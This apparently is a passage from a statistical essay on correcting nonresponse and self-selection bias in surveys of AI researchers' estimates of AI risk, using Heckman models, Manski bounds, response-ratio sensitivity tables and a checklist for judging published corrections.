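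Bradley and colleagues show that if a share f of the population answers, Heckman's model implies a data defect correlation of ρφ / √(f(1 − f)), where φ is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. Multiplying this by √((1 − f) / f) and σ gives the error, ρσφ / f. Since φ / f is λ, the error equals ρσλ, the selection bias in Heckman's model. The data defect correlation doesn't require a normal distribution, but we can't calculate it without knowing the true average.

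The table compares the Facebook survey with the Norwegian survey and with the earlier invented example, in which ESPAI's true average was 12% rather than the reported 16.2%.

| Survey | Share of the population who answered | Data defect correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, vaccination | 0.1% | 0.007 | 11 points |
| Norway, employment, no payment | 45.7% | 0.11 | 6 points |
| Norway, employment, highest payments | 51.6% | 0.23 | 11 points |
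| ESPAI, extinction risk (invented) | 15% | 0.08 | 4 points |

The Norwegian correlation under the highest payments is about 30 times the Facebook one, but the errors are the same size because the Facebook survey reached such a small share of the people it was meant to represent. Surveys of AI safety leaders also reach a small share of their population. Suppose 59 people represent a population of 20,000 whose estimates have a standard deviation of 23 points. A correlation of 0.04 would then shift the average by 17 points, nearly the whole gap between the leaders' mean of 34% and ESPAI's 16%.

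Bias doesn't necessarily cancel out when we compare rounds of the same survey. The vaccine surveys' errors were only a few points in January 2021 and grew as more people got vaccinated, so both large surveys exaggerated the increase. Bradley and colleagues note that this could happen even if nobody's willingness to answer changed. Similarly, a change in ESPAI's results between rounds could reflect both a real change in opinion and a change in bias, and the two could also offset each other.

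### Looking for a substitute for official records

The closest precedent for correcting a survey of AI researchers may be the National Survey of Academic Researchers, used in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025). The survey team emailed 131,672 people, and 3.33% completed it. The team randomised reminders and offered people nothing, a lottery for a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both the lottery and the vote. Every type of incentive and reminder significantly increased participation, so the researchers used them as instruments in a Heckman correction.

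This shows that the method is practical for surveys of academics, but not that the corrected answers are accurate, since nobody knows what the other 97% would have said. A survey team that randomises both payments and reminders can at least calculate a separate correction from each. If the two corrections differ as much as they did in Norway, the team will know that a single scale of reluctance doesn't fit the data.

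AI researchers leave some public evidence of their beliefs. Before sending invitations, a team could count how many people on its list had signed public letters warning of extinction from AI. Signatures are on record whether or not someone answers the survey, so the team could calculate the exact data defect correlation for signing.

Suppose 4% of the people invited had signed such a letter, compared with 6% of those who answered. With a 15% response rate, the correlation between signing and answering would be about 0.04. If risk estimates had the same correlation with answering, the survey's average would be about 2.3 points too high.

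That last assumption is doubtful. Someone who signs public letters may be more willing to respond to requests, whatever they think about AI. Lafférs and colleagues' election data also showed that the correlation can differ greatly between questions. Still, a large difference in signing rates would be direct evidence that concern about AI risk affects who answers. No existing survey of AI researchers provides such evidence.

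The distinction between active and passive nonresponse also applies to field entry, which none of these studies examined. Some people consider working in AI safety and decide against it, while others never consider it. Higher pay would mainly attract the first group. In the earlier example, the worried and unworried graduates who considered the field were equally likely to enter it. If higher pay doubled the entry rates of both worried and unworried graduates, the specialists' average estimate would still be 23%, so an analyst using pay as the instrument would wrongly conclude that the specialists represented all graduates.

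## Reporting a range when no single correction is credible

When reasonable corrections disagree as much as the two in Norway did, and no official records show which is better, an analyst can instead report a range from the lowest to the highest population value compatible with the data. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that a single corrected figure nearly always requires untestable assumptions about the missing answers, which these bounds avoid.

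### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is a good case to try it on. About 4,271 machine learning researchers received an invitation, and 738 (17.3%) replied. Among those who answered the question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

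Let m be the share of nonrespondents who would have said the same. Then

share of everyone invited = 0.173 × 48% + 0.827 × m.

The survey contains no information about m. If m is zero, the share is 8%, and if m is 100%, the share is 91%. The mean has similarly wide bounds. Respondents gave an average probability of 14%, so the average among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2% to 85%. (Some of the 738 responses were partial, so the true bounds are slightly wider still.)

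The distance between the bounds equals the share of people who didn't reply, so surveying more people doesn't narrow it unless the response rate rises. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a New York Times/Siena College poll with 1,532 respondents and a response rate of 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about nonrespondents, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

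Dominitz and Manski recommend publishing the midpoint of the bounds because it minimizes the largest possible error. For ESPAI 2022, that would be 50%, plus or minus 41 points. This would be a poor way to report a survey about AI risk, because the midpoint is close to 50% for any yes-or-no question with such a low response rate, and readers might mistake it for what researchers believe. It seems safer to publish both bounds.

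Worst-case bounds are even less useful for the median. Because 83% of the people invited did not respond, the median would be 0% if all of them had answered 0%, and 100% if all of them had answered 100%. In *Nonparametric Bounds on the Income Distribution in the Presence of Item Nonresponse*, Vazquez-Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest (1999) give the general rule that the data limit the median on both sides only if at least half of the people reply.

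Even a 50% response rate would not have helped ESPAI much. A quarter of its respondents answered 0%, so more than 67% of the people invited would have had to reply before we could be sure that the whole group's median was above 0%. Because 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, we would have needed a response rate above 96% to be sure that the median was below 10%.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

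The worst cases are possible only if nonrespondents are very unusual. The true share could be 8% only if every researcher who would give 10% or more had replied to the survey. Few people would believe that, so adding assumptions is reasonable. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. An analyst can therefore add assumptions one at a time and report the range after each.

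One option is to limit m directly. For the election poll, Dominitz and Manski suppose that between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents support Trump, because about two-thirds of voters identify with a party and those voters are split evenly between the two parties. This reduces the margin from 49 points to 20. For ESPAI, limiting m to between 20% and 60% would give a range of 25% to 58%. But AI researchers have no recorded equivalent of party identification, so those limits would be guesses.

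Another option is to assume that nonrespondents don't differ much from respondents. If m is within 10 points of 48%, the share among everyone invited is between 40% and 56%. The survey data can't refute such an assumption, however many people answer, so its justification has to come from outside the survey.

### How much more likely were worried researchers to reply?

Judging how people decide whether to reply may be easier than guessing what nonrespondents believe. If researchers who would give 10% or more (the "worried") were r times as likely to reply as the others, the odds of being worried are r times as high among respondents as among everyone invited. In ESPAI, 48% of respondents were worried, so the odds were 0.48 / 0.52, or 0.92. If r is 2, the odds among everyone invited are 0.46, so 32% of them are worried.

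| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, relative to others | Response rate among the worried | Response rate among others | Worried share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 13% | 26% | 65% |
| Equally likely | 17% | 17% | 48% |
| 1.5 times | 22% | 15% | 38% |
| 2 times | 26% | 13% | 32% |
| 3 times | 35% | 12% | 24% |
| 5 times | 53% | 11% | 16% |

The worst-case figure of 8% corresponds to a ratio of about 10, with a 100% response rate among worried researchers.

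In an online forum discussion of the 2023 round, two commenters disagreed about how large the ratio might be. One, a critic of the survey, argued that nobody can rule out serious bias when only 15% reply, and noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. Respondents were probably younger than nonrespondents, more often academics, and more familiar with earlier rounds of the survey. A friend of the critic, a computer science professor, also thought the results did not match colleagues' opinions.

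The survey's defender asked how large the bias was supposed to be. The defender thought it implausible that opinion about risk changed response rates by a factor of 3, and would have been surprised by even a factor of 2. The invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and the largest measured differences in response rates, such as between academics and people in industry, were about 1.5 to 1. Many other traits could also affect whether someone answers an email. If opinion about risk alone doubled the response rate, many of those traits presumably could too, but they can't all have such large effects at once. The defender concluded that if 40% of respondents were worried, the true share might be 30% or 50%, and the critic did not offer a different figure.

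The defender's arguments are reasonable, but the comparison with academia and industry isn't decisive, because an opinion about a survey's subject could affect participation more than a person's employer does. Surveys where the true answer is known are better evidence, because the same formula gives the ratio exactly. In the Norwegian survey, employed people were 1.3 times as likely to take part as others when nobody was paid, and 1.6 times as likely with the highest payments. In March 2021, vaccinated adults were about 1.6 times as likely as unvaccinated adults to take part in the Facebook survey. By May that survey's error had grown to 17 points, which requires a ratio of at least 2 whatever the true vaccination rate was.

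So a ratio of 1.5 between two groups' response rates looks ordinary and 2 is possible, although this evidence concerns employment and vaccination rather than opinions. If neither worried nor unworried AI researchers were more than twice as likely to respond as the other group, between 32% and 65% of those invited were worried. Even if worried researchers were five times as likely to respond, about one in six of those invited were worried. The claim that a substantial minority of these researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome is therefore fairly secure, but the claim that about half did is not.

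Of the 52% of respondents who answered below 10%, slightly fewer than half answered 0%. So if response rates differed only between worried researchers and everyone else, the true median would be above 0% and below 10%, however much more likely worried researchers were to reply. But if they were just 8% less likely to reply than others, the true median would be 10%, twice the published figure.

### Assuming that nonrespondents are no more worried

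Some critics would accept the weaker assumption that nonrespondents are no more worried than respondents, without specifying the size of any difference. Vazquez-Alvarez and colleagues similarly assumed that high earners were more likely to withhold their income in their survey of 2,207 Dutch adults, 8% of whom did not report it.

For ESPAI 2022, the assumption lowers the upper bound on the worried share from 91% to 48% and leaves the lower bound at 8%. It also caps the median at 5%, with no lower limit above zero. The assumption is as compatible with no bias at all as it is with much lower true figures. Adding a maximum ratio of 2 narrows the range for the worried share to 32–48%.

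Several things could make the assumption false. AI Impacts found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than others and gave higher risk estimates. One such group doesn't prove the assumption false, because the assumption concerns nonrespondents as a whole, but there may be others. For example, researchers alarmed about AI might distrust a survey about its progress, while enthusiasts answer it gladly.

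People at both extremes may also be less likely to respond. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *Partial Identification under MNAR Data*, cite evidence that people with very low or very high earnings are less likely than others to report them. If researchers who would answer 0% and those who would answer 50% both tend to ignore surveys, nonrespondents could be more worried on average than respondents even though many are sceptics. In Norway, Dutz and colleagues chose the direction of a similar assumption based on whom the payments attracted, and the resulting bounds excluded the true value for all six outcomes.

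Randomised payments can narrow the range without any assumption about the direction of self-selection. Each payment group has its own worst-case bounds, and if payment doesn't change anyone's answer, the true share must lie within all of them. But suppose 8% of an unpaid group and 30% of a paid group reply, and 48% of the respondents in each are worried. The bounds are 4% to 96% for the unpaid group and 14% to 84% for the paid group, so the unpaid group doesn't narrow the range. Vazquez-Alvarez and colleagues often found that bounds from different groups did not overlap, which is evidence that an exclusion restriction is false. With response rates of 8% and 30%, the bounds always overlap, so this check can't detect a false restriction.

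Public evidence of belief might help more. West and colleagues use recorded traits that predict the answer and whose averages are known for the whole population. They then vary a number φ from 0 to 1. At 0, participation depends on the recorded traits but not on the answer itself, and at 1 it depends on the answer but not on the traits. In the earlier invented case, 4% of the people invited, but 6% of respondents, had signed a public letter about extinction from AI. Respondents to ESPAI 2023 gave an average risk estimate of 16.2%. If signing has a correlation of 0.3 with risk estimates, the average among everyone invited would be roughly 15.6% when φ is 0 and 9.7% when φ is 1. This range is useful, but it depends on the letter being a reasonable guide to belief.

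### Varying ρ for field entry

Worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful for field entry. If 5% of the target population enters the field, the bounds on any share are 95 percentage points apart. An analyst can instead keep Heckman's model and report the corrected figure for several assumed values of ρ.

In the running example, the entrants' mean is −1.144 in log-odds (24%), 5% of people enter, λ is 2.063 and σ is 1.5. The population mean is then

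−1.144 − ρ × 1.5 × 2.063.

| ρ | Population figure | Entry rate among people who would say 5% | Entry rate among people who would say 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 45% | 12% | 4% |
| 0 | 24% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 0.8% | 95% |

The last two columns classify people by the estimate they would give after specialist work. A ρ of 0.9 is hard to believe because it means that nearly everyone who would put the risk at 50% enters the field, and surely many such people keep their old jobs. A ρ of −0.3 means that people who would say 5% are three times as likely to enter as people who would say 50%, which seems odd for a field that recruits partly by arguing that the risk is serious. That leaves ρ values from about 0 to 0.6, which give population figures from 24% down to 4.7%.

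The table keeps σ at 1.5 for simplicity. If we instead chose σ in each row to match the spread of the entrants' answers, as in the earlier one-group example, all five rows would fit both the average and the spread.

This is why we can't tell from the specialists' answers alone which row is right. *Inference for Non-random Samples* (Copas and Li, 1997) adds a parameter for the degree of non-randomness to some simple statistical models and examines its profile likelihood. To calculate the profile likelihood, the analyst fixes this parameter at one value, fits the other parameters as well as possible, records how probable the data are, and repeats this for other values. If the curve is nearly flat, as it probably would be with only 59 specialists, the data hardly favour one value over another.

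Copas and Li also find that allowing for slight non-randomness increases the uncertainty of estimates, sometimes substantially. In the field entry example, a ρ of only 0.1 lowers the population figure from 24% to 19%. This shift of 0.31 in log-odds is about as large as the margin of sampling error for 59 answers.

Medical researchers often fix the strength of selection at several values. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, which concerns an online trial to help people stop smoking, explains that statisticians generally discourage estimating the full selection model because the fit is fragile. It instead tries nine values for the link between smoking and responding. *Copas-Heckman-Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare-Event Meta-Analysis* applies Heckman's two equations to selective publication by journals, with ρ linking a study's result to its chance of publication.

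A table like this can show how little selection it takes to overturn a result. *Education and HIV incidence among young women in KwaZulu-Natal* finds that school attendance is associated with a lower rate of new HIV infections if ρ is 0. The association is no longer statistically significant at a ρ of −0.1, and it has changed sign by −0.15. An AI risk survey could likewise report the value of ρ at which the corrected figure crosses an important threshold. With σ at 1.5, the corrected figure in the field entry example is above 10% when ρ is below 0.34, and above 5% when ρ is below 0.58.

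The KwaZulu-Natal analysis also needed a limit for ρ and used −0.364, the value that would apply if selection on unrecorded factors were as strong as selection on recorded ones. This is a sensible benchmark when the records cover the main causes of selection. For AI safety, its magnitude would probably be too small, because age, sex and citations explain little about why people enter the field, and worry about AI, which is unrecorded, may be a large part of the reason.

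Newer methods also require this judgement. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) replaces ρ with two quantities that measure how strongly an unrecorded factor predicts the outcome and how strongly it predicts selection. The method calculates the largest bias possible for any pair of values, but researchers still have to decide which values are plausible.

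### Judging a published correction

If someone does publish a selection-corrected estimate of AI risk, readers should look for six things:

1. The target population, including anyone who had no chance of appearing in the data. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* lists a non-zero chance of selection for everyone among the standard assumptions of such corrections. A survey of summit attendees fails it for people the organisers would never invite.
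2. The instrument, and a specific reason to think that it is unrelated to beliefs about AI except through participation. If there is no instrument, the analyst should say that the correction depends on the assumed distribution.
3. The strength of the first stage, meaning how much the instrument changed participation. A weak instrument magnifies every other error, so the rate in each group matters more than whether the difference is statistically significant.
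4. The assumed distribution, with results for at least one alternative and an explanation of how the analyst treated answers of 0%.
5. A sensitivity range over ρ or the response ratio, with the value at which the main conclusion would change.
6. The uncorrected figure beside the corrected one, on the same scale. In Norway the uncorrected employment rate was closer to the truth than Heckman's correction, and a reader who saw only the corrected figure could not have known how much of it came from the model.
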